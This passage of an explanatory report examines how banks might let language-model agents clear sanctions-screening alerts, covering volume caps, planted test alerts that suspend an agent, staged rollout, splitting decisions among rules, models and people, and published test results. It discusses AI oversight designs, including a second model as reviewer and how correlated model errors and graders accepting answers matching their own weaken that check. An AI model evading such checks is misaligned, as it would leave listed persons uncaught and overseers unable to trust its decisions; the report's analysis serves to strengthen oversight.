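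A volume cap matters because software repeats its mistakes quickly. At the speed of the SymphonyAI trial, fifty agents running all day would process more than 7,000 alerts. If they began to treat Turkish spellings of a name as different names, a cap of 500 clearances a day would limit the wrong clearances to at most 500 before somebody checked that day's sample.

### Suspending the agent

Random samples catch common mistakes but often miss rare ones. If an agent has cleared 5,000 alerts and one is a miss, a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of containing it. A bank can learn more by planting test alerts on invented customers whose names are altered spellings of real list entries, and blocking any action that results. If the agent clears one of these alerts, the software withdraws the agent's permission to clear alerts until a person has found out why. Hsu and colleagues use pass-or-fail conditions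 like this, which they call floors, so that a good average can't hide a critical failure.

A change of model or prompt should also suspend the permission, because the earlier tests were run on a different system. The approval for Hsu and colleagues' triage agent lapses after a month, or sooner if the model, tools, scope or controls change materially. Han also calls for renewed approval when the arrangement of agents changes, or when the bank no longer keeps the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision.

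The bank may not know when a model's behaviour has changed. Han points out that an outside provider can alter it while the bank's own settings stay the same, and that fixing the version number doesn't preserve everything around the model. In Han's credit experiment, a routine update moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, which was enough to cross the line between approval and refusal. Running the same test alerts every day would catch some of these changes even if the provider didn't announce them.

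Changes to the watchlist are harder to handle. According to the FCA, the British conduct regulator, Starling found in January 2023 that it had been screening customers against only a fraction of the full sanctions list since 2017. The FCA later fined the bank £29 million. An agent could have judged every alert correctly without revealing the fault, because missing entries raise no alerts. So the software should compare the number of entries it has loaded with the number on the official list, and suspend automatic clearing if they differ. But official lists change often, and an agent that stopped for every new name would seldom run. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the test alerts after routine additions, and to require fresh approval when there is a new list, a new data format or a mismatch in the number of entries.

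### Starting small, and going back

SymphonyAI's guide advises clients to simulate its overlay on past alerts first, then use it for something low-impact such as sorting the queue, and to let it close low-priority alerts automatically only after a period of live monitoring. McKinsey similarly advises, in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, starting with one focused use, showing that it works, and then expanding. For sanctions alerts, a careful start might go as follows.

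1. **Shadow running.** The agent decides live alerts alongside the analysts, who can't see its answers, and nothing it decides takes effect. The bank adds planted cases, because real matches are too rare to test it. If an agent misses 2% of listed people, the bank needs about 150 planted cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one miss.
2. **Sampled clearing.** The agent closes one narrow group of alerts, such as those where both records have full birth dates that are decades apart. People check every closing at first, and then a shrinking sample.
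3. **Wider authority.** The bank relaxes one limit at a time, so that if results get worse it knows which change to reverse.
4. **Withdrawal.** After a failed test the agent drops back a stage. It can go on gathering evidence and writing proposals while people make the decisions.

Letting agents close alerts within set limits costs more than vendors' headline figures suggest. McKinsey estimates that 30% to 50% of the agents in a network may have to work on quality assurance and traceability, and it still expects people to make the final decisions.

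A bank that has cut its level 1 team to save money will hesitate to suspend the agent, because thousands of alerts a day would go to analysts who can't get through them. It could plan for this by keeping enough trained staff to cover a suspension, or by limiting the agent's daily volume to what the remaining analysts could handle.

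## The case for dividing each decision between rules, models and people

A few lines of ordinary code would stop an agent from misreading the swapped day and month in Abdurrahman Nadir's alert, by swapping them back and comparing the dates again. Ordinary code is much worse at recognising Abdurrahman as a Turkish spelling of Abd al-Rahman, which a language model can often do. If the alert depends on whether Nadir's birth certificate is convincing, the bank probably wants a person to examine the certificate.

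People who take the third position therefore think that "how much autonomy should the agent have?" is too coarse a question. One alert contains several judgments, and the bank can assign each to the rule, model or person that makes it most reliably. For Nadir's alert, a deterministic rule would compare the dates and report a minor discrepancy. A model would compare the names and report a variant spelling. A second rule would apply the bank's policy to those two findings and escalate the alert, and an investigator would settle it with the birth certificate. The model compares only the names, so it cannot misread the dates.

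Huyut recommends a similar division, in which a deterministic rule checks the date and every doubt about a name is escalated. Most published evidence comes from narrower systems, which divide the work differently.

### A cascade for comparing names

A cascade settles the easy cases with a fast method that takes little computation and passes the rest to a slower one that takes more. Allen and Hatfield designed theirs because language models are slow. Their larger models needed almost half a second for each pair of names or addresses, while the fuzzy methods compared 400 pairs in about seven milliseconds. The cascade scores each pair from 0 to 100.

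1. If the two strings are identical, the score is 100.
2. If they differ, the software calculates a "weighted ratio", which runs several fuzzy methods, adjusts their scores and keeps the highest. A result below 45 becomes 0, and a result above 98 becomes 100.
3. If the result lies between those bounds, a language model compares the strings and gives the score.

For example, the similarity between the names Mellat Insurance Company and Mellot Insurance Corp. falls between the lower and upper bounds, so the model would score the pair.

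Allen and Hatfield took organisation names and street addresses from OFAC's entries for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and six western European countries. They paired each of the 689 strings with itself, a random other string, a plausible variant and a plausible near miss, making 2,756 pairs. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write the variants and near misses in small batches for human review. A larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and Amazon then scored the pairs.

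Without the cascade, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives and 11% more detections than the best fuzzy method, averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and the same gain in detections. In a timing test on 400 pairs, the cascade cut the larger models' average runtime by 45%, from 180 seconds to 99, with almost no change in accuracy.

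In the same study, simple rules closed much of the gap in detection between the models and fuzzy matching. On the raw text, the models detected 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method. When Allen and Hatfield first applied 54 replacement rules, such as changing "ltd" to "limited", the lead shrank to about 17%, and the weighted ratio reduced it to 11%. But the rules hardly changed the models' lead on false positives. Abbreviations follow patterns that people can write down in advance, but telling a variant from a near miss seems to require some knowledge of companies and streets.

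These results are weak evidence about an alert like Nadir's, because the study left out personal names. All ten countries also use the Roman alphabet, although Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on OFAC's lists. Allen and Hatfield compared ready-made pairs rather than searching a full list, as a production system would. Their models, which included Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, now have successors. They chose the bounds of 45 and 98 by checking fuzzy scores against the right answers, so a bank would have to find its own bounds.

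The lower bound needs the most care, because no model or person reviews a pair that scores 44. The time saved depends on where the bank uses the cascade. In a search of a full list, nearly all pairs are obviously different, so the lower bound could save far more than 45%. At level 1, the screening software has already removed the dissimilar pairs, so the model would have to read most of the remaining ones. The cascade also ends with the model's score, so it doesn't specify when a person should decide.

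### Evidence beyond the name

Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are named Khalid Mehmood and have addresses in Punjab, but they have different fathers and national identity numbers. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) uses them to show how name matching fails. The cascade would give the pair a score of 100 at its first step. That score correctly reflects their identical names but doesn't help decide whether they are the same man. A rule that compares identity numbers would tell them apart.

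Smith and colleagues, from Oxford and OpenSanctions, built a public test from 755,540 pairs of records, most of them judged by OpenSanctions' analysts. More than a third are pairs of people, so the test fills part of the gap that the Federal Reserve study left. The researchers used it to compare language models with OpenSanctions' older matcher, a fixed formula that combines 18 features such as name similarity, dates and identifiers.

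The formula rejected 0.6% of the true matches but wrongly joined about 62% of the pairs that were different. GPT-4o rejected 0.9% of the true matches and wrongly joined about 4% of the different pairs. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model from Anthropic, wrongly joined fewer but rejected 8% of the true matches. About a third of the pairs are true matches produced as by-products of other merges, so the low rejection rates may not carry over to harder pairs.

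OpenSanctions had set the formula's threshold low to catch every possible match, which gave analysts extra reviews to do. The models mainly made mistakes by failing to recognise the same name in two scripts, or by treating a small slip, such as a date that was off by one, as proof that the records described different people. The test prompt included an instruction to look for conflicts, which probably made the second kind of mistake more common. A date rule with the right tolerance would prevent many of those mistakes, but preventing the cross-script ones would take a better model or a person who reads both scripts.

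### A second model that looks for objections

OpenSanctions uses a two-model pipeline to find duplicate records. A conventional matcher first selects pairs of records with enough structured evidence in common. One model then decides on each pair, as an analyst would, and the other looks for reasons to doubt that decision, as a senior reviewer would. A person reviews only the pairs on which the two models disagree.

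People supply part of the judgment in advance by writing instructions for each kind of list. The instructions for terrorist lists warn the models not to merge the Real IRA, the Provisional IRA and the Continuity IRA. Those for lists of senior politicians explain that the CIA's list of world leaders is often out of date.

In one case, the pipeline compared two records of a politician from mainland China, one of which came from a Chinese-language Wikipedia entry. The name in Chinese characters, birth month and ethnicity all matched, so the first model proposed a merge. The second model flagged a conflict: one record listed him as a National People's Congress delegate for Ningxia, and the other as a delegate for Gansu. Delegates represent a province or region, so the difference was unlikely to be a typing error, and the pair went to manual review. A matcher that compared only names, dates and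 identity numbers would have missed the conflict, which was in the descriptive text.

A bank would have to reverse this design. OpenSanctions is merging watchlist records, and the reviewer in the Ningxia case objected to a match, but for a bank a wrong clearance is worse than a wrong match. The bank's second model should look for reasons why the customer might be the listed person. It needs to run only when the first model proposes to clear, because every other case goes to a person anyway.

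OpenSanctions gives no error rate for the pipeline. Before the pipeline existed, people decided every pair that lacked perfect structured evidence, and many plausible duplicates went unreviewed. The models have cleared much of that backlog, but people no longer see a pair when both models make the same mistake.

### Whether two models fail independently

Suppose each of two models wrongly clears 2% of listed persons, and the bank clears an alert only if both models clear it. If their mistakes were independent, the bank would wrongly clear 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of listed persons, or one in 2,500. If they always failed on the same people, the second model would catch no one the first had missed, and the miss rate would stay at 2%.

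Between those extremes, the joint miss rate depends on the correlation *r* between the two models' mistakes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. When both models have the miss rate *p*, they miss the same person at a rate of *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 2% and *r* at 0.5, that is about 1%. The second model then catches only about half of the first one's misses, and the joint miss rate is about 25 times what the bank would expect if it assumed independence.

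*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results. If the same range held for sanctions alerts, a second model would reduce a 2% miss rate to between 0.8% and 1.3%. That would be a useful improvement, but much smaller than the reduction to 0.04% expected if the models' errors were independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting may exaggerate how strongly models' errors correlate, since an event nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

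*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. This figure doesn't transfer directly to alerts, where there are only two possible decisions and two wrong models necessarily agree. The most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when different companies had made them, so a bank that pairs the two best models it can buy may get less protection than it expects.

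Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A senior-reviewer model could approve a bad clearance for the same reason. Kim and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the test data in the Federal Reserve study. Allen and Hatfield kept GPT-4o out of the scoring so that the test would be independent of the models it tested, but using a different developer's model may not be enough to ensure that.

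Huyut's experiment, which did use sanctions alerts, is more encouraging. One of his three models treated small date discrepancies as conflicts. Another treated names as different because of word order or typing errors. The third cleared alerts despite recommending escalation in its explanation. Models with such different weaknesses may well miss different listed people, but confirming this would require counting the listed people that two of them both cleared.

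The bank doesn't need a second model for two of those three weaknesses. A date rule would deal with the first. For the third, the bank could ignore the model's decision and have software work out the result from the model's stated findings, so that "variant spelling" and "minor date discrepancy" always lead to escalation. A second model would be most useful for the remaining judgments about names. The bank should choose it by running several candidates on the same planted alerts and counting the misses they share.

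### An agent that asks for a missing rule

In the systems described so far, an alert goes to a person because a score is uncertain or two models disagree. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, an agent that asks for help when it detects a gap in its own knowledge. The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and presented ARIA in the industry track of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ARIA screens applicants for TikTok Pay accounts against risk lists, and a match usually stops the account from opening.

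ARIA first decides whether the applicant and the person on the list are the same, using a language model and a store of rules and past answers. It then works through a set of questions about that decision, such as what evidence supports it, what ARIA assumed, and whether ARIA has seen a similar case. It uses the answers to rate its confidence as high, moderate or low. If the rating is moderate or low and ARIA has not reached a fixed limit on questions, it sends a specific question to a compliance expert.

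In an invented example from the paper, an applicant called Li Xiaoming has the same birth date as a listed Li Xiao Ming, whose nationality is unknown. ARIA assesses them as a match. It has a rule for ignoring the space in the name but detects that it has none for a missing nationality, so it prompts the expert for both the right decision and the missing rule.

ARIA stores the expert's reply with a date and compares it with its existing rules. If the new rule replaces an old one, the old one no longer applies. If ARIA can't determine whether the new rule is a replacement or an exception, it sends the expert a follow-up question. In a test with 100 questions, this version found 83% of the matches. A version that could ask only for the right decision found 79%, so the explanations seem to have helped.

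He and colleagues tested ARIA on 11,846 real TikTok Pay cases, including 156 matches, in chronological order. The table gives their results with GPT-4o as the underlying model.

| Method | Expert questions allowed | Matches found | Non-matches recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without expert help | 0 | 71% | 65% |
| Model that asks when a simple confidence score is low | 1,000 | 87% | 79% |
| ARIA | 1,000 | 89% | 80% |
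| ARIA with no effective limit | 3,121 | 94% | 88% |

Access to experts made a large difference, but ARIA's self-questioning added less. With 1,000 questions, ARIA found 139 of the 156 matches, and the method that used a simple confidence score found 136. That difference is too small to show that ARIA is better at finding matches, though it also recognised more of the non-matches.

ARIA missed about nine matches even with no effective limit on questions, when it asked roughly one for every four cases. An expert would presumably have caught those matches if asked, so ARIA probably rated its confidence as high in most of them. It can only ask about gaps it detects. It also wrongly matched almost 1,400 people to the lists, any of whom could have been refused an account.

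He and colleagues give the human experts a perfect score on both measures, probably because the experts' decisions served as the answer key. The experts took about 12 minutes per case, while ARIA averaged 25 seconds even with no limit on how many questions it could ask. The company has since put ARIA into use. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer model might do better, but the test is unusual in using real screening cases and counting the matches the agent missed.

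The rule store can also preserve an expert's mistake. If a tired expert answers that a missing nationality never matters, ARIA will apply that answer to later applicants until somebody corrects it. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate and available experts. Every stored rule can change the agent's decisions, so a bank that suspends an agent's authority to clear alerts whenever its prompt changes should be just as careful when adding a rule. It could have a second person approve each new rule, then rerun the test alerts before the rule takes effect.

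### Where the divisions can fail

A deterministic rule depends on the accuracy of its data. If a model misreads the birth year on Nadir's passport scan as 1961, the date rule will correctly find a conflict between 1961 and 1981, and the bank will clear the alert for a false reason. The bank should therefore take dates from the passport's machine-readable zone or from verified records where it can, and send the case to a person if two sources differ.

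Rules also need people to anticipate the exceptions. Allen and Hatfield point out that "St." can stand for "street" or "saint", so a rule that expands it will sometimes get an address wrong. In Huyut's test, a rule that required an exact birth date match missed 49% of the listed persons who had raised an alert, because he had slightly changed the dates for about half of them. A badly written rule repeats its mistake in every case it covers, although the mistake is easy to find and correct.

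A harder objection is that splitting an alert into parts can hide what the parts mean together. A slightly different birthday, an unusual spelling and a shared home town may each look unimportant when checked separately, while an experienced analyst would find the combination suspicious. One answer is to let any single check escalate an alert, but require all of them to agree before the bank clears it. This reduces misses but increases escalations. The person who receives the alert needs to see all the findings side by side.

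The bank still has to decide who may close an alert, but dividing the work can make that choice easier. An alert that a date rule alone can settle needs no language model and is the easiest to close automatically. Analysts' time is much better spent on alerts that depend entirely on a model's assessment that two similar names belong to different people.

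## How often AI models clear a listed person

The choice among the three positions depends heavily on how often a model clears a listed person. If that almost never happens, having an analyst confirm every decision mostly wastes effort. If it happens to one listed person in 50, the invented bank with five listed customers has about a one in ten chance of clearing at least one of them. The most useful public estimate comes from Huyut, who tested three language models on alerts for which he knew the right answer.

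### Invented customers and real lists

Huyut built 12,200 synthetic customers from 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of these customers, 1,200 were listed people. Their names took six forms, with 200 customers for each: the exact listed name, a listed alias, a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name, a Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name, a name with its parts reordered or one missing, and a name with one or two typing errors. Half of the listed people had a date of birth that matched the list. The other half had a small discrepancy that the bank's policy tolerates, such as the swapped day and month in Abdurrahman Nadir's case.

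The other 11,000 customers were not listed people. Some shared a listed person's name but were born at least five years before or after any date of birth listed for that name. Others shared a listed person's exact date of birth but had a different, similar-looking family name. The rest had random dates of birth and either common Turkish names or names made by recombining parts of listed names.

A fuzzy search raised 5,823 alerts, covering 1,117 of the 1,200 listed people. Huyut sent each alert to three open-weight models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Google's Gemma 4 31B. A bank can download open-weight models and run them on its own computers. This is often the only practical choice for Turkish banks, which must keep their main systems in Turkey and face strict limits on sending personal data abroad.

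Each model applied the bank's written policy to the alert. It had to classify the name as the same, a variant or different, and the date as a match, a minor discrepancy or a conflict. It then had to give a decision and a reason.

Huyut ran simple rules on the same alerts for comparison. The most important was a policy rule, which applied the date part of the policy exactly and cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted. It could not judge whether two similar names were different, so it escalated everything else. Before running any model on the study data, Huyut wrote down his hypotheses and tests and hashed them cryptographically so that any later change could be detected.

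### A safety test passed by mistake

A model passed the safety test if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate minus the policy rule's was below two percentage points. All three models passed at first, but Huyut then found an error in his data, and all three failed without the faulty records.

| Method | Miss rate, all alerted listed people | People missed without the faulty records (of 1,097) | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
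|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 0 | 135.5 |
| Policy rule | 1.8% | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 17 | 0.6 |

Huyut found the error because the rule missed 20 listed people. The rule clears someone only when the dates of birth conflict, and he had not meant to give any listed person a conflicting date, so it should have missed nobody. He traced all 20 misses to the program that created small date discrepancies by changing one digit of the day. When the result was 0 or above 28, the program set the day to 18. A listed person born on the 30th could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy counts as a conflict.

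The error affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had triggered an alert. The rule cleared all 20, as the policy required. Two of the models went against the policy and escalated all 20, and the third escalated 19, which made the models look about as safe as the rule. Without these customers, the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2% of listed people, and the confidence intervals reached 2.5 to 3.2 points. Huyut reports both analyses. He also admits he overlooked a warning in the pilot, where two faulty records had caused the rule to show a miss rate of 1.8%.

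Huyut designed the listed customers so that their dates would never conflict with the list, so the rule's perfect score doesn't show that a bank's date rule would catch every listed person. A real listed person may carry false papers, or the list may have the wrong date, and the same rule would then clear the alert.

All three models saved work compared with the rule. Gemma escalated only seven innocent customers, while the rule escalated 298. The saving came from customers who shared a listed person's exact birth date and had a similar surname, because only a judgment about the name can clear them. Such customers are presumably rare in a real bank, where a date rule alone might remove most false alerts. Models would save more work on entries that give only a year of birth or no date, because a date rule can seldom clear customers matched to those entries.

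Gemma did best on both misses and workload. But there were so few misses that the models' confidence intervals overlap, and the test can't establish which model is safest.

### How each model failed

In 18 of its 21 misses, DeepSeek called a minor date discrepancy a conflict, contrary to the policy it was given. It missed 3.6% of the listed people whose dates had a minor discrepancy but only 0.2% of those whose dates agreed, so it handles alerts like Nadir's worst.

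Gemma had more trouble with names. In 11 of its 17 misses, it treated a reordered or mistyped name as a different name, and in the other six it treated the dates as conflicting. Its tendency to treat names as different probably also explains why it escalated so few innocent customers.

In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly described the name as the same or a variant and the date as compatible, but cleared the alert anyway. The policy requires escalation when the name and date match in this way. An analyst who read only the explanation would have found no error. Under an arrangement like FIS's, where a person confirms each recommendation, the analyst would have to notice that the recommendation contradicts the explanation.

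These problems are hard to see in the averages. The models classified the date correctly in more than 98% of alerts, and their decisions followed from their own findings at least 98.6% of the time. But most of the listed people they cleared were in the few alerts where they misclassified the date or made a decision that didn't follow from their findings.

### A rule for the dates and a model for the names

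Huyut recommends that software compare the dates and the model judge only the name, but did not test this division of work. The bank would clear an alert on the name alone only if the model was confident and the customer's name was not a near-transliteration of the listed one. Software would also check that each decision followed from the model's stated findings. People would review a sample of the cleared alerts, particularly those the model cleared because it thought the names were different. Sampling escalated alerts would be less useful, because a person already sees them.

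The published counts give a rough idea of how much this would help. If the date rule prevented every miss caused by a supposed date conflict, and the consistency check prevented every clearance that contradicted the model's findings, DeepSeek would miss three of the 1,097 listed people, Qwen one and Gemma 11. These numbers are optimistic, because a model that sees only the names might judge them differently. Gemma missed the fewest people when it made the whole decision, but it would miss the most under this division, because its mistakes are concentrated in the part of the decision that the model would still make. A bank should therefore test a model on the exact job it will do.

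The condition about near-transliterations may be hard to apply. Huyut wanted a model to judge names because a fuzzy score can't tell a new spelling of a listed surname from a different surname. If the bank used a fuzzy score to enforce the condition, many innocent customers with similar surnames would go back to the analysts, and the bank would lose much of the saving.

### Listed people whom the search never finds

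The fuzzy search raised no alert on 83 of the 1,200 listed people, while the models cleared between 17 and 25 of the rest. About four-fifths of the misses therefore happened before a case reached any model or analyst.

Handing cases to a human cannot correct the search's failure to find those 83 people. Of them, 62 had a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name, and the search found only 69% of people in that group. Another 19 had a Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name, and two had typing errors in their names.

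Adding an embedding search found 22 more listed people and raised 1,560 more alerts, or about 71 for each additional person found. The policy rule escalated only two more listed people, because it relied on the fuzzy name score and most of the new matches scored below the threshold. The models escalated 20 to 22 more. This is the strongest evidence in Huyut's experiment for using a model at level 1, because a bank that searches more broadly can't judge the names it finds with a rule based on the original search score.

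Huyut gave each of his six name forms the same weight, so a real bank's search could do better or worse than his overall 93%. Financial supervisors have found similar weaknesses in the systems banks use. FIN-FSA (2026), the Finnish supervisor, found that most firms' systems detected sanctioned parties well when the names exactly matched the official lists. FI, the Swedish supervisor, tested the systems of 19 banks, and none identified every listed name. AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* describes a test by the British regulator, the FCA, in which 90% of alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party when the names were exact, but only 75% did when the spelling varied slightly. AML Analytics sells tests of screening systems, so it has an interest in such findings, though they are consistent with Huyut's.

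### Why a higher F1 score can hide more misses

Researchers often summarise a matching system in one number, the F1 score, which combines two others. Recall is the share of true matches that the system recognises, so the miss rate is 100% minus recall. Precision is the share of the pairs it calls matches that really are matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

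A system scores well on F1 only if precision and recall are both fairly high. But F1 gives missed matches and false matches equal weight, even though they aren't equally bad for a bank.

The table converts some results from OpenSanctions Pairs, the public test by Smith and colleagues, into errors per 10,000 pairs. About 7,690 of those pairs are true matches.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | True matches rejected | Different pairs joined |
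|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' older formula | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 45 | 1,407 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.8% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 43 | 1,166 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0% | 96.1% | 97.5% | 304 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 611 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 68 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 101 | 126 |

GPT-4o had the best F1 score of all the systems tested, but its recall was 99.11% against the formula's 99.42%, so it rejected about 50% more true matches. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected almost 14 times as many true matches as the formula, but its F1 score was four points higher because it made about 675 errors in total and the formula made about 1,450. At a bank, each rejected true match could be a listed person whose alert the system clears.

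A system that called every pair a match would be equivalent to escalating every alert. It would save no work, but it would miss no true matches. Its F1 score would be 87%, so a bank that chose by F1 would rank it below a model that rejects 8% of true matches.

F1 also depends on how common true matches are. They make up 77% of the pairs in this test but about 0.1% of the alerts at the invented bank, which has 5,000 false alerts and five true ones. At its test error rates, GPT-4o would escalate about 200 of those false alerts, so its precision would drop to about 2% and its F1 from 99% to about 5%. Recall doesn't depend on how common false alerts are, so a bank should ask a vendor for recall and the number of false escalations separately.

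The true matches that followed automatically from other merges may also inflate recall. If every system recognised all of them, the formula would have missed about 1.0% of the remaining matches, GPT-4o 1.6% and Opus 4.5 14%.

OpenSanctions has also moved from the formula in the table to a newer matcher, logic-v2. According to OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025), logic-v2 compares first names only with first names and family names only with family names. It converts names from one script to another only where the conversion is reliable. OpenSanctions' *Adopt logic-v2 as the API default result scoring algorithm* claims that the new matcher significantly reduces false alerts. Smith and colleagues didn't include logic-v2, so the models' lead over a modern rule-based matcher may be smaller than their results suggest.

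### Names in other scripts

Differences in script between names caused many of the models' misses in OpenSanctions Pairs, although only 3.8% of the pairs had one record in Latin script and one in a non-Latin script. A system could therefore fail on many of these pairs and still have a high overall score.

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can fail to match two names for one person even when both are in the same script. The researchers took 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia. Each pair contained a person's usual name and another of their names, such as a birth name or pseudonym. The researchers asked five models whether the two names belonged to one person, and changed only the script. When asked in Marathi, a small Qwen model recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari,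 the script of Marathi and Hindi. On a smaller set in Malayalam, a south Indian script, it recognised 5.3%. It almost never matched the names of two different people, so nearly all its errors were missed matches, which would clear a listed person.

These percentages aren't miss rates for sanctions alerts, because a model generally has to know something about a person to recognise their pseudonym. The Qwen model also dates from 2024 and had no dates of birth or written policy to work with. But among names with similar spellings, which are closer to what a screening system finds, the model still recognised 32.1% of pairs in Latin letters and only 10.8% in Devanagari.

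A small Gemma model accepted 92% of the matching pairs in Devanagari, but also about three-quarters of the pairs that named different people. Sarvam-M, a model adapted for Indian languages, had a much smaller gap between scripts than a Mistral model of the same size, but it also matched many pairs that named different people when asked in Marathi.

Much of the Qwen model's problem was a badly placed cut-off. The researchers measured how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no" on each pair. In Malayalam, a randomly chosen matching pair scored higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair 92.5% of the time, even though the model answered "no" to nearly all of them. The researchers then added a fixed number to every score and tested the change on 120 people with names in Devanagari, set aside for testing. The share of matches recognised rose from 5.8% to 80.8%, while false matches rose from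 0.8% to 5.0%. A bank that runs its own model could make the same correction, but it would need test cases in each script to find the right number.

Converting the names to Latin letters automatically did not reliably help. Five conversion schemes reproduced a person's usual Latin spelling at most 4.5% of the time. When the researchers used the usual spelling, the model did as well as it had on the original Latin names. A bank should therefore store the Latin spelling from a customer's passport alongside the name in its original script, rather than depend on software to produce that spelling.

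These results are directly relevant to Huyut's proposal, because a model that judges only the name can't use a matching birth date as evidence against clearing a listed person. Any weakness with a script therefore has a greater effect on its decision.

### An agent that gathers its own evidence

In the tests by Huyut, Smith and Gopal, the models received all the evidence they were supposed to use. An agent that has to search for evidence can also miss a listed person because it never finds the right page.

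*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent built at the University of Luxembourg to find adverse media, meaning public reports that link a person to crime or corruption. The agent searches the web for a name and retrieves the top ten results. For each page, it estimates how likely the page is to describe the right person, how negative the description is, and how risky the reported activity is. It uses these estimates to produce a score between 0 and 1, with a written explanation.

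In tests with three models, the agent's average scores clearly separated four groups of people. Computer scientists averaged 0.015 to 0.029, politically exposed persons 0.063 to 0.087, people on regulators' warning lists 0.167 to 0.179, and people on OFAC's sanctions list 0.730 to 0.863.

But the average scores don't show how many listed people the agent would have missed. An average of 0.863 could mean that everybody scored close to 0.863, or that 86% scored 1 and 14% scored 0. Chernakov and colleagues report that scores varied more among the sanctioned people than in the other groups, but they don't choose a cut-off or give a miss rate. The test may also have been easy, because a search for someone on OFAC's list will often find news of the sanctions. A person who uses another spelling, or whose crimes appear only in the local press, is much harder to find. The agent reads only English-language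 sources, and the researchers acknowledge that it can confuse people with common names.

### Newer models and real customers

The same model can have very different miss rates in different tests. GPT-4o without expert help missed 29% of the matches in He and colleagues' real TikTok Pay cases, compared with 0.9% in OpenSanctions Pairs. It also wrongly matched 35% of the non-matches in the TikTok Pay cases, compared with about 4% in OpenSanctions Pairs. A stricter or looser cut-off would not raise both error rates. The TikTok Pay cases were probably harder, and the model lacked the compliance team's rules. This suggests that results from tidy public data may be optimistic.

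Huyut used rules to generate every spelling variant and typing error, so his data were tidier than a bank's would be. He also gave half of the listed people a minor date discrepancy, but the true share is unknown. He measured a miss rate of 1.9% for DeepSeek. That rate would be much closer to 0.2% if such discrepancies were rare, and closer to 3.6% if nearly all listed people had one.

These tests also don't establish how the strongest current models would perform. Huyut tested models of moderate size and turned off the step-by-step reasoning that models can do before they answer. He expects that larger or reasoning models may do better, which is plausible, especially for mistakes such as Qwen's clearances that contradicted its own findings. But the results from Smith and colleagues are a reason not to assume it. Among the three Claude models in the table, each later one had higher precision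 and lower recall, and the newest rejected 14 times as many true matches as the oldest. The later models may have more strictly followed the prompt's instruction to look for conflicts. If so, a differently worded prompt might recover many of the missed matches, but a bank that upgraded its model without repeating its tests could start clearing more listed people.

Huyut did not give his alerts to human analysts either, so his study does not show whether the model's miss rate of about 2% is better or worse than that of the level 1 team it would replace.

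## What each error costs and when a case should be escalated

Whether a bank can accept an agent that misses about 2% of listed people depends on what a miss costs, how many alerts are true matches, and what it costs to have a person review alerts instead. From these, the bank can calculate the probability of a true match above which it should escalate an alert.

### Who pays for each error

An error often harms someone other than whoever made it. If a bank misses a listed person, the harm falls first on the people the sanctions are meant to protect, and the bank pays a penalty only if an authority finds out. If the bank freezes an innocent customer's money, the harm falls on the customer.

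| Error | Who bears the cost | Can the bank undo it? | Official penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed listed person | The public, then the bank | It can freeze what is left, but rarely recovers money that has gone | US: up to $377,700 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. UK: up to £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater |
| Wrongful freeze or refusal | The customer | It can lift the freeze, but not repair a lost contract or a missed rent payment | None in either authority's penalty rules |
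| Late report | The bank, and the authority that lacks the information | It can still file, but not on time | US: up to $3,642 in the first 30 days and $7,289 after that. UK: usually a warning at first, later £5,000 or £10,000 |
| Needless review | The bank, and the customer who waits | No, but the loss is small | None |

A late report costs little unless the bank leaves it unfiled for a long time. If the report is on blocked assets, OFAC can add $1,459 to the base penalty for every 30 days it is overdue, for up to five years. A report one year late could therefore cost about $25,000, which is still far below the maximum penalty for a single missed match.

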